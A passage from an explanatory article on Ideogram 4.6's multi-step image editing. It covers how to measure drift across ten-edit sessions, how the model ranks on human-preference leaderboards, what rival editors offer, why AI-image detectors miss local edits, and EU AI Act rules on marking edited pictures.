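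Each photo goes through four sessions of ten edits: identity edits and local edits, each with and without the square as a context window. Each edit after the first starts from the file the API returned for the previous one. The sessions are this long because *MTEdit* found that models that look equally good after one edit can be much worse by the eighth. The 800 edits cost $48 in Medium, and a trial with five photos costs $12. If the 4.6 endpoint rejects the window, one can crop the square and paste the result back by hand.

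The identity sessions, which ask for no change, repeat the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. They need no masks, but a perfect score would prove little because Ideogram's software might copy the whole source when the model makes only tiny changes. The local sessions are closer to real use. A session can also mix the two, as in one demonstration where *ACEdit* follows each of five edits with two instructions to keep the image as it is.

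After each turn, one can calculate PSNR and LPIPS against both the first picture and the previous one. Each score should be calculated separately for the area outside the square and for the part inside it that no mask has covered so far. The areas should be the same for sessions with and without a window. With a window, the error outside the square should be exactly zero. If it isn't, either the software doesn't copy the pixels exactly or the file format is lossy. Comparing the scores inside the square with and without a window shows whether the window also reduces drift where the model is working.

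Because averages can mislead, the evaluator should also report the error in the worst block of 64 by 64 pixels and the signed average difference in each colour channel, which reveals a colour cast. In the identity sessions, the PSNR against the first picture also gives a clue to the cause of the errors. Between the first and tenth turns, it should fall by about 10 decibels if the errors are random and by about 20 if they always go in the same direction. If the whole picture has shifted by a pixel or two, the evaluator should align it with the original before scoring and report the shift separately.

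The local sessions also need a score for instruction following, because a model that returned the same file ten times would have an infinite PSNR and an LPIPS of 0 without making any edits. Two people who don't know which sessions used a window should compare each result with the previous picture and decide whether the requested change is there. After the tenth turn, they should check whether all the earlier changes are still present. Software can do some of this work, but less reliably. In the study by Chen and colleagues, human raters agreed with one another 85.5% of the time, while the automatic system matched them 81.3% of the time and a vision-language model alone 75.2%.

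A session then counts as a success only if all ten changes are present and the background stays above a limit set in advance, such as 30 decibels against the first picture. This standard is demanding, because a model that gets each edit right 95% of the time would complete all ten in only 60% of sessions. With 20 photos, a 60% success rate has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, so the test can detect only a large benefit from the window.

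## How does Ideogram 4.6 rank against other image editors?

Ideogram 4.6 ranks first on a benchmark for series of edits. Its predecessor ranked only 18th when it joined a general image-editing leaderboard. Both rankings are based on people comparing two models' pictures and choosing the one they preferred.

### First place for series of edits

The scores below come from Multi-step Image Edit, a benchmark run by Rapidata, a company that collects people's judgements of AI output. Ideogram publishes the scores, and AlternativeTo dates them to 17 November, two days before the model's release, so Rapidata must have had access to 4.6 before the public did.

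If Rapidata uses the usual chess-style scale, a model with a lead of *d* points should win this share of its comparisons:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The last column allows for the uncertainty in both scores, treating their errors as independent. For the two Ideogram models, the combined uncertainty is √(32² + 30²), or about 44 points.

| Model | Score | 4.6's lead | Comparisons 4.6 should win | Range with uncertainty |
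|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideogram 4.6 | 1,892 ± 32 | | | |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 1,866 ± 30 | 26 | 54% | 47–60% |
| Seedream 5.5 | 1,805 ± 29 | 87 | 62% | 56–68% |
| FLUX 3 Image | 1,697 ± 27 | 195 | 75% | 71–80% |

Ideogram 4.6's lead over Seedream 5.5, ByteDance's model, is about twice the combined uncertainty, so it is probably real. Ideogram 4.5 is also clearly ahead of Seedream, by 61 points. But 4.6's lead over 4.5 is only 26 points, which is well within the uncertainty. If the ± figures are 95% intervals, as is common, the odds are about seven to one that 4.6 is really better, which falls short of the usual standard of proof. The improvement would be small in any case, with 4.6 winning 54 out of 100 comparisons against 4.5.

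Combining the uncertainties in this way can be too cautious, because errors that affect all the scores alike cancel out in the difference between two scores. On Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*, for example, most of the leading models have intervals of ±8 points, which would combine to about 11, yet a difference of about 8 is enough to tell two models apart. If the same proportion held for Rapidata, a clear lead would have to exceed about 31 points instead of 44, and Ideogram 4.6 would still not have a clear lead over 4.5.

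The size of the intervals also suggests roughly how many votes are behind each score. On Artificial Analysis, the four models with the fewest votes have about 1,500 to 2,200 each, with intervals of ±11 to ±18 points. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so an interval of ±32 would correspond to roughly 250 to 480 votes, assuming Rapidata calculates its intervals similarly. A direct comparison of 4.6 and 4.5 would need about 1,400 votes to have a good chance of confirming a preference as slight as 54%.

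Votes are also less informative if many of them concern the same few photos. When ten people judge one pair of pictures, we learn more about that pair than about the two models. For someone choosing an editor, 400 votes on 200 photos would be much better evidence than 400 votes on 20.

It is unclear how many edits each series contained and what Rapidata asked its raters, and both affect what the score means. Drift is hard to see after two edits but can dominate the comparison after ten. If the raters saw only the final pictures, they could notice blotchy skin but not that the woman with the handbag had become a different woman. If they also saw the original, they could penalise both. If they were asked only which picture was better, they would also favour attractive changes that nobody had asked for.

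That last problem has affected other leaderboards. GPT Image 1.5 led a human-preference ranking even though Jiang and colleagues placed it second from last for consistency. Ideogram's first place on Rapidata's benchmark therefore shows that people like its edits, but it is weaker evidence that the background stays the same. Only a comparison with the original can establish that.

The ranking also gives only one score for 4.6, which has four quality modes, so the score may not apply to edits made in Very low mode. Settings can matter as much as the version number, and OpenAI's models may be an example. On one leaderboard from Arena (2026), a website where visitors vote on the output of AI models, GPT-Image-2.6 Flare at medium quality is 33 points behind the older GPT-Image-2.5 Flare.

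### Ideogram on general editing leaderboards

The latest rankings from Arena and Artificial Analysis predate Ideogram 4.6, so the best available guide to how Ideogram's recent models do on general editing is the ranking of Ideogram 4.5. That model entered the Image Edit Arena in 18th place with 1,351 points on 30 September, the day of its release.

Artificial Analysis ranked 79 models in late September, just before the release of 4.5, and none came from Ideogram. Its voters see two edits of the same image, made with the same instruction, without knowing which model made which. Most voters are recruited through Prolific, a service that finds participants for studies, and the ranking also includes votes the public cast before 2026.

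Arena has a separate ranking for edits that use several input images, such as putting a product from one photo into a scene from another. On 16 November it covered 48 models and listed 9.7 million votes. No Ideogram model was in the top 15. The table shows each company's highest-placed model in each of the two rankings.

| Company | Arena, several input images (16 November) | Artificial Analysis (late September) |
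|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst: 1st, 1,527 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst: 1st, 1,181 |
| Microsoft | MAI-Image-2.7: 3rd, 1,458 | MAI-Image-2.6: 3rd, 1,135 |
| Google | Nano Banana 2.1: 6th, 1,432 | Nano Banana 2: 8th, 1,108 |
| ByteDance | Seedream 5.0 Pro: 8th, 1,412 | Seedream 5.0 Pro: 11th, 1,106 |
| Meta | Muse Image: 9th, 1,400 | Muse Image: 6th, 1,117 |
| Black Forest Labs | Not in the top 15 | FLUX.2 [klein] 9B: 35th, 1,015 |
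| Ideogram | Not in the top 15 | Not listed |

Scores from different boards can't be compared, because each board has its own starting point. Artificial Analysis, for instance, fixes FLUX.2 [dev] at 1,000. Ideogram 4.6's score of 1,892 on Rapidata's benchmark therefore doesn't show that it is better than a model with 1,527 on Arena's.

Only the gaps between scores on the same board are meaningful, and percentages of a score are misleading. MiniMax H3-Image, the best open model on Arena, is 160 points behind the leader. On the usual scale, the leader would win about 72% of their comparisons, even though MiniMax's model has 89% of the leader's score. MiniMax's model is still worth considering for a company that needs open weights.

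### Can a model lead on series and trail on single edits?

Drift, the damage that builds up over repeated edits, may explain Ideogram 4.6's rank. Every edit on Artificial Analysis starts from an undamaged picture, so keeping a picture intact through ten edits in a row doesn't improve a model's rank.

Suppose people prefer model A's first edit to model B's in 60% of comparisons, which corresponds to a 70-point lead. If A drifts faster, it might lose 30 points relative to B with each further edit. B would then overtake A at the fourth edit, and by the eighth, A would be 140 points behind and win only 31% of comparisons.

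These numbers are invented, but the ranking of real models can also change over repeated edits. In *MTEdit*'s eight-edit comparison, Nano Banana 2 had slightly better image quality than GPT Image 2 after the first edit but clearly worse quality after the last.

Following instructions matters as well as stability in a series of edits, because mistakes accumulate. A model that leads on single edits because it follows instructions well should therefore have an advantage in a series too. Ideogram's models would have to preserve pictures well enough to outweigh that advantage.

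Different voters could also change the rankings, but probably not this much. *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that on 4 September Microsoft's model ranked second for image editing on Arena and first on Artificial Analysis. The leading companies in the table above are also in a similar order on both boards, even though the rankings come from different voters and were recorded nearly two months apart.

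Ideogram may have done well in Rapidata's ranking because it faced fewer strong rivals. Rapidata's top four includes nothing from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google, the three companies that do best on Arena's leaderboard for editing with several input images. Their models either scored below FLUX 3 Image or weren't included.

If GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst took part in the test of edit series, it must have finished at least 108 points behind Seedream 5.5. On Artificial Analysis, which compares single edits, it was 75 points ahead of Seedream 5.0 Pro. ByteDance's newer version would probably explain only part of that swing of more than 180 points. OpenAI's model could have lost the rest by drifting badly over a series, which would be strong evidence that results on single edits don't reliably predict results in long sessions. If OpenAI's model didn't take part, Ideogram's first place shows only that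 it beat a weaker field.

Rankings by type of edit can help test the drift explanation. If Ideogram's strength is preserving a picture, its models should do best on small local changes and worst on edits that combine several pictures into a new one. Those edits use Generate, where there is no original background to preserve.

The available ranks fit this prediction. Ideogram 4.5 scored 1,351 on the Image Edit Arena. That score would have placed 14th in the ranking for editing several images, but no Ideogram model reached the top 15 there, so 4.5 either did worse on that kind of edit or hadn't entered. This evidence is weak because the scores are from different dates, and a model with no special strength in preservation could show the same pattern. A stronger test would have the same people compare the same models after the first edit and again after the tenth.

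### What rivals offer for repeated edits

OpenAI makes much the same promise as Ideogram. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), published on 8 September, says that the model is better at changing only what the user asked for, that earlier changes are more likely to survive later ones, and that image quality doesn't degrade over a long conversation. The announcement illustrates this with videos made of successive images but gives no measurements.

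ChatGPT users can comment directly on the part of the picture they want to change. Developers can choose between Flare, which is faster and the default for most purposes, and Sunburst, a slower version of the model that gives tighter control from one edit to the next. OpenAI recommends Sunburst for finished campaign images and product photos, the market Ideogram targets with its handbag example.

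Version 2.6 followed on 4 November, fifteen days before Ideogram 4.6. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) promises faster generation and more control over rounds of editing, while keeping characters, products and brand details consistent. According to TrustList's *GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst* (2026), developers can now also mark the region of an image they want to change, including with supported 2.5 models.

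A marked region shows the model where to edit, as a mask does in Precise Edit. But in its September announcement, OpenAI promises only to keep other details the same, which is weaker than promising identical pixels.

OpenAI's developer reference also describes an "input fidelity" setting for GPT Image 1.5, which can be high or low and controls how closely the model tries to follow its input images, especially facial features. According to the reference, developers should leave the setting out for GPT Image 2. High input fidelity can make a face more recognisable, but it doesn't guarantee that any pixel stays unchanged.

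Microsoft AI's announcement of MAI-Image-2.6 emphasizes that the model can combine people, products and styles from several pictures, and can look up information on the web to get details right. It makes no claim about series of edits. The model works at up to 1.5K, so a square picture at that size has about a seventh of the pixels of one at 4K. It ranked first on Artificial Analysis only briefly, as OpenAI's two 2.5 models had overtaken it by late September. Ideogram's first place on Rapidata's benchmark could be just as short-lived.

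Nano Banana 2.1 was Google's highest-ranked model on Arena's leaderboard for multiple input images. It was about 60 points ahead of Nano Banana 2, enough to win around 59% of comparisons between the two. *MTEdit* tested only the older model, so its results don't show whether Nano Banana 2.1 also holds up better over a series of edits.

### Launch comparisons and single demonstrations

Ideogram has published its own comparisons of 4.6 with 4.5 and, when it launched 4.5, of that model with its rivals. They show which kinds of edit the company thinks it does well, but they are much weaker evidence of how often its model wins, because a seller can choose which pictures to show. If a company's new model had a true win rate of 54%, it would win on about 11 of 20 photos on average. A launch page with only those 11 photos would make the small improvement look like a complete victory.

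Outside testers have less reason than the company to choose favourable pictures, but they often try only a few. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* describes an early test of Images 2.5 in which a friend of the reporter wanted to extend her arm tattoo. ChatGPT produced four designs from a photo and a description. The friend asked for lighter lines in places, circled a spot she wanted changed in a specific way, and then asked for a midpoint between the revised versions. The reporter also found the new model much better than the old one at keeping people and pets recognisable.

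The tattoo session is close to how people edit, with vague requests and changes of mind. But the friend was choosing a new design, so they might not have noticed or minded small changes they hadn't requested. Someone retouching a campaign photo would mind them much more.

A user with early access to Ideogram tried something closer to that, making ten edits in a row to a photo of a garage. A test like this can show that a long session is possible without obvious damage, which was beyond the leading open models of 2025. It can also reveal a fault that a launch page would leave out. But it can't show how often the model succeeds. Even if all ten edits come out well, the true success rate for a single edit could be as low as 74%, since a model with that rate would still manage ten in a row about one time in twenty. The ten edits also share one photo, and a good result on a garage is weak evidence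 of how well the model edits skin or the grain of leather.

Comparing Ideogram 4.6 with a rival on a single photo gives only limited evidence of which is better. Suppose one model completes 60% of ten-edit sessions and another completes 40%. If each runs one session, there is a 48% chance that both succeed or both fail, a 36% chance that only the better model succeeds, and a 16% chance that only the worse one does. With 20 sessions each, the better model would complete more of them about 87% of the time.

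OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* gives similar advice to developers who are switching models. It recommends collecting typical requests, including difficult ones with faces, exact lettering and product shapes, and running them on both models with the same instructions, reference images and picture size. Developers should also repeat each request to see how much the results vary, and test complete editing sequences. A shop that sells handbags would learn more from testing its weekly edits on a few dozen of its own photos than from any of these leaderboards.

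## Can others tell that a picture was edited this way?

Anyone who has the original photo can find the change in seconds by subtracting one picture from the other, but finding it without the original is much harder. When software copies everything outside a small context window, most of the result is still a real photograph, and AI detectors tend to classify it as one. A label from the editing service is more dependable, but some labels disappear when a file is re-saved, and it is unclear whether Ideogram attaches any.

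### Why detectors miss a local edit

Developers usually train detectors to separate real photographs from wholly generated pictures. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found that most detectors react to what the autoencoder removes, such as the faint noise of the camera's sensor, rather than to generated content like leather with an implausible grain. A model that redraws a whole photo therefore leaves a trace everywhere, even where nothing seems to have changed.

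The team used three versions of each of 30,000 photos of faces, streets, rooms and everyday objects. The first was the untouched photo. For the second, an open image model replaced one region and redrew the rest. The third combined the same replaced region with the original pixels around it, much like the result of an edit with a context window. The median edit covered about 4% of the picture, close to the 4.3% covered by the window in Ideogram's handbag example. Half the pictures in each test were real, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

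| Detector | Accuracy, rest redrawn | Accuracy, rest original | Edits found, rest redrawn | Edits found, rest original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% | 89.0% | 11.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% | 97.9% | 19.5% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% | 97.5% | 64.9% |
| Hive (commercial) | 91.4% | 54.8% | 83.4% | 10.2% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6% | 55.5% | 86.2% | 12.0% |

Three-quarters of the edits covered a fifth of the picture or less, and B-Free's accuracy on those was only 56%, so it is less of an exception than it looks.

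Another experiment shows that the autoencoder triggers the detection. Corvi2023 flagged 1% of untouched photos as fake, but 91% after the photos had passed through an autoencoder without being edited. The detector can therefore flag a picture that contains no generated object and miss one that does.

A detector's failure to flag a photo is only weak evidence against this kind of edit. Suppose a newspaper editor thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has altered a photo, and Hive finds nothing. At the rates in the table, the chance falls to 14% if the suspected edit would have redrawn the whole photo, but only to 47% if it would have kept the background's original pixels.

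These results may not apply exactly to Ideogram. The main test covered three old models, including Stable Diffusion 1.4, but not Precise Edit. A newer autoencoder that loses less detail should leave a fainter trace, and in a comparison of four systems, fainter traces were harder to detect. An edit made without a window may be easier to detect, because the trace could cover more of the picture. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) similarly distinguishes edits confined to a mask from full regeneration, the usual method in chatbots, which can leave signs across the whole image.

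### Searching for the edited region

The edited region contains evidence of the edit. One detector based on CLIP, a network that links images with text, was right 56% of the time on whole pictures with original backgrounds, but 87% when it saw only the edited region. Hive, another detector, improved less, from 55% to 60%.

A detector normally has no information about where a photo might have been edited, so it would have to check the whole photo. The handbag photo divides into 24 squares of about 1,000 pixels a side. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine squares, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one square in 21% of genuine photos this size (1 − 0.99²⁴). Smaller squares would fit the handbag better but cause more false alarms. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), a collection of images circulating online, therefore includes pairs of edited and original photos, so that a detector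 has to flag the edit and accept the original.

Nebioglu and colleagues improved detectors somewhat by training them on a mixture of redrawn and original backgrounds. With the best mixture, detectors reached 69% accuracy on edits with original backgrounds, but only 59% when the edits came from a model absent from training. Ten times as much data added about 7.5 percentage points. If that trend continued, reaching 90% would take more than 500 times as much data, so the team expects better results from detectors that learn to judge each patch separately.

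Locating the edit was no easier. The best detector scored 0.486 on a measure of overlap between the area it marked and the area actually edited, where 1 is perfect. If the measure averages the overlap for edited and unedited areas, as is common, a detector that marked nothing would score about 0.48 on a picture with 4% of its area edited.

JPEG compression at quality 80, blurring and an added spot of light each reduced the detectors' accuracy much less than the original background did. Hive's accuracy stayed at 88% or above and Sightengine's at 69% or above, whereas edits with original backgrounds brought both close to guessing.

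People did somewhat better than the commercial services on these edits. In a test, 153 participants recognised 64% of the edits with redrawn backgrounds and 56% of those with original backgrounds. Nebioglu and colleagues call the second figure close to guessing, but participants wrongly suspected only 28% of the real photos, half that rate. If half the pictures were real and half were edits with original backgrounds, participants would be right about 64% of the time, compared with 55% for Hive. However, they knew they were looking for AI edits, unlike someone scrolling past an advertisement.

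### Signed records

An editing service can label its output so that people don't have to guess whether a picture was edited. One way is to attach a signed record that follows the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to Google Cloud's *Content Credentials*, the record describes the file's origin, the tools used and the edits made.

Black Forest Labs' *C2PA and Content Credentials in FLUX outputs* describes the record, called a manifest, which contains statements such as "an AI model generated this image". It also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the pixels, which ties the record to one picture. The company signs a summary of the record with a cryptographic key, so others can check who issued it and whether anyone has changed it since.

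If Precise Edit recoloured the handbag in a photo with such a record, the old hash would no longer match, even though most of the pixels were the same. An editor that supports the standard would add a new manifest linked to the earlier one. The chain could show that a camera took the photo and an AI model later changed it. This works for edits of any size, so a signed record suits local edits well.

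The record accompanies the picture, so the two can be separated or stop matching. Saving a PNG as a JPEG breaks the match with the hash, unless the program issues a new manifest. OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images* warns that platforms, editing tools and file conversions can remove the record, so a missing record doesn't show that a photo is genuine.

### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in an image's pixels that software can recognise. It can survive the loss of metadata and sometimes a screenshot, but it carries less information than a signed record. OpenAI puts both a C2PA record and SynthID, a watermark developed by Google, into images from ChatGPT and its API. Black Forest Labs describes using a watermark to link a picture back to its record after someone has removed the metadata.

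Watermarks are harder to combine with a context window. A watermark across the whole photo would slightly change the background, so Ideogram could no longer return those pixels exactly as sent. Watermarking only the window would avoid this, but would give a detector far fewer watermarked pixels to analyze.

A simple model shows how much less. Suppose the watermark adds a known pattern of strength *a* to each pixel, and the detector adds up the matches over *n* pixels. The signal grows as *n* · *a*, while random variation of size *s* per pixel grows only as √*n* · *s*. The ratio is

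signal / noise = √n · a / s

The window covers 4.3% of the handbag photo, so if the detector is given the window's location, the ratio is √0.043, or about a fifth, of what a watermark over the whole photo would give. If it instead adds up the whole photo, it also collects noise from the unmarked background, and the ratio falls to about a twenty-fifth. Real watermarks are more sophisticated, but they still have less room in a smaller area. Shrinking the photo for a website reduces that room further, and cropping out the handbag removes the mark entirely.

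Existing watermarks could also mislead. If someone uses Ideogram to edit an image from ChatGPT, most of OpenAI's watermark would remain in the copied background. A detector might then correctly report that OpenAI's model made the picture but give no sign that another company's model changed it.

### What Ideogram attaches and what it allows

Ideogram's usage policies and the usage rules in its API agreement don't mention C2PA records or invisible watermarks. A developer can check a returned file for a C2PA record with a program that reads them, but finding an unannounced watermark would usually require its maker's detector.

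Ideogram's *Developer API Agreement and Policy* (2024) requires developers to state in their app or website that Ideogram's model created the output, for instance with the words "Powered by Ideogram". This credit appears where people make the picture and isn't attached to the picture itself.

Both documents forbid uploading images of people without their consent. Ideogram's *Usage Policies* (2024) sets the same rules for the app. The ban applies to the upload, whatever the user then changes. Recolouring a handbag in a photo of a woman who hasn't agreed would break it, even if her face stayed the same. Read literally, the rule also covers passers-by in the background. A fashion company would normally have its models' consent, but might not have asked whether that consent covers AI editing.

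Ideogram bars users from presenting the output as entirely human-made or as a photograph of a real event, and from using the service for political campaigning. It encourages them to disclose the use of AI when they share a picture, but doesn't require it. Ideogram can act against a customer who breaks these rules, but the rules don't help someone who comes across the picture later tell that it was edited.

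### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide image generators or editors to mark the output in a form that software can read, and to make a means of detection available. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, but Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me* explains that systems already on the market by then had until 2 December. Both dates have passed, so it no longer matters whether Ideogram 4.6, released in November, counts as a new system or an update to an older one. The law also applies to companies outside the EU that offer their systems there.

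The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that marks should survive common alterations as far as technically feasible. They accept metadata alone, which is less robust, only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system. An image editor would therefore probably need more than a signed record. A watermark would be the obvious addition, although it conflicts with exact copying.

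One way for a company to show compliance is to sign a voluntary code of practice. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes the code's approach as several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs had signed by the end of July. Ideogram was not on the European Commission's list as of 21 September. A company that hasn't signed can still comply with the law, but it has to demonstrate that its own measures are adequate.

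### Do a new colour, a missing object and an altered face need marking?

Article 50(2) exempts AI that assists with standard editing and AI that doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning. According to the guidelines, standard editing prepares existing content for publication without generating anything new. Whether a change is substantial depends on its effect on meaning, style or intent, so an edit isn't exempt just because it keeps most of the photo's pixels unchanged. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

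The recoloured handbag is a borderline case. The guidelines exempt minor colour adjustments, and even turning a black-and-white photo into a colour one, but require marking for extreme colour changes that alter the message. Changing the bag from pale blue to burgundy leaves the same bag in the same scene, which favours an exemption. But customers use the colour in an advertisement to see what they can buy, and changing it in a police photo of stolen property could lead someone to identify the wrong bag. The exemption seems reasonable for a bag in the background but doubtful for the product on sale.

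A picture needs to be marked if removing an object changes its meaning and substance. Deleting a bicycle behind the woman probably wouldn't change them, but deleting one from a photo of a road accident would. The final text is more lenient than the Commission's May draft, which treated object removal and colourisation as substantive changes without this qualification, according to the law firm Covington.

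An altered face is the clearest case of the three. The guidelines exempt red-eye removal and blurring, but require marking for a replaced face, a substantial facial modification, or a change to someone's skin colour or body shape. If the result looks like an authentic picture of an existing person, it may also be a deepfake under Article 50(4). An organisation that uses it professionally must then disclose the manipulation to viewers separately and visibly. This duty has applied since August, with no extension for older systems.

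Drift complicates all three cases. The exception depends on how the output differs from the input, not on what the user asked for, so a colour correction that accidentally gives the woman a different face could require marking. In a long session, ten edits could each be minor compared with the previous picture and still add up to a substantial change. Ideogram could avoid judging every request by marking all its output, since the guidelines exempt minor edits but don't forbid marking them.
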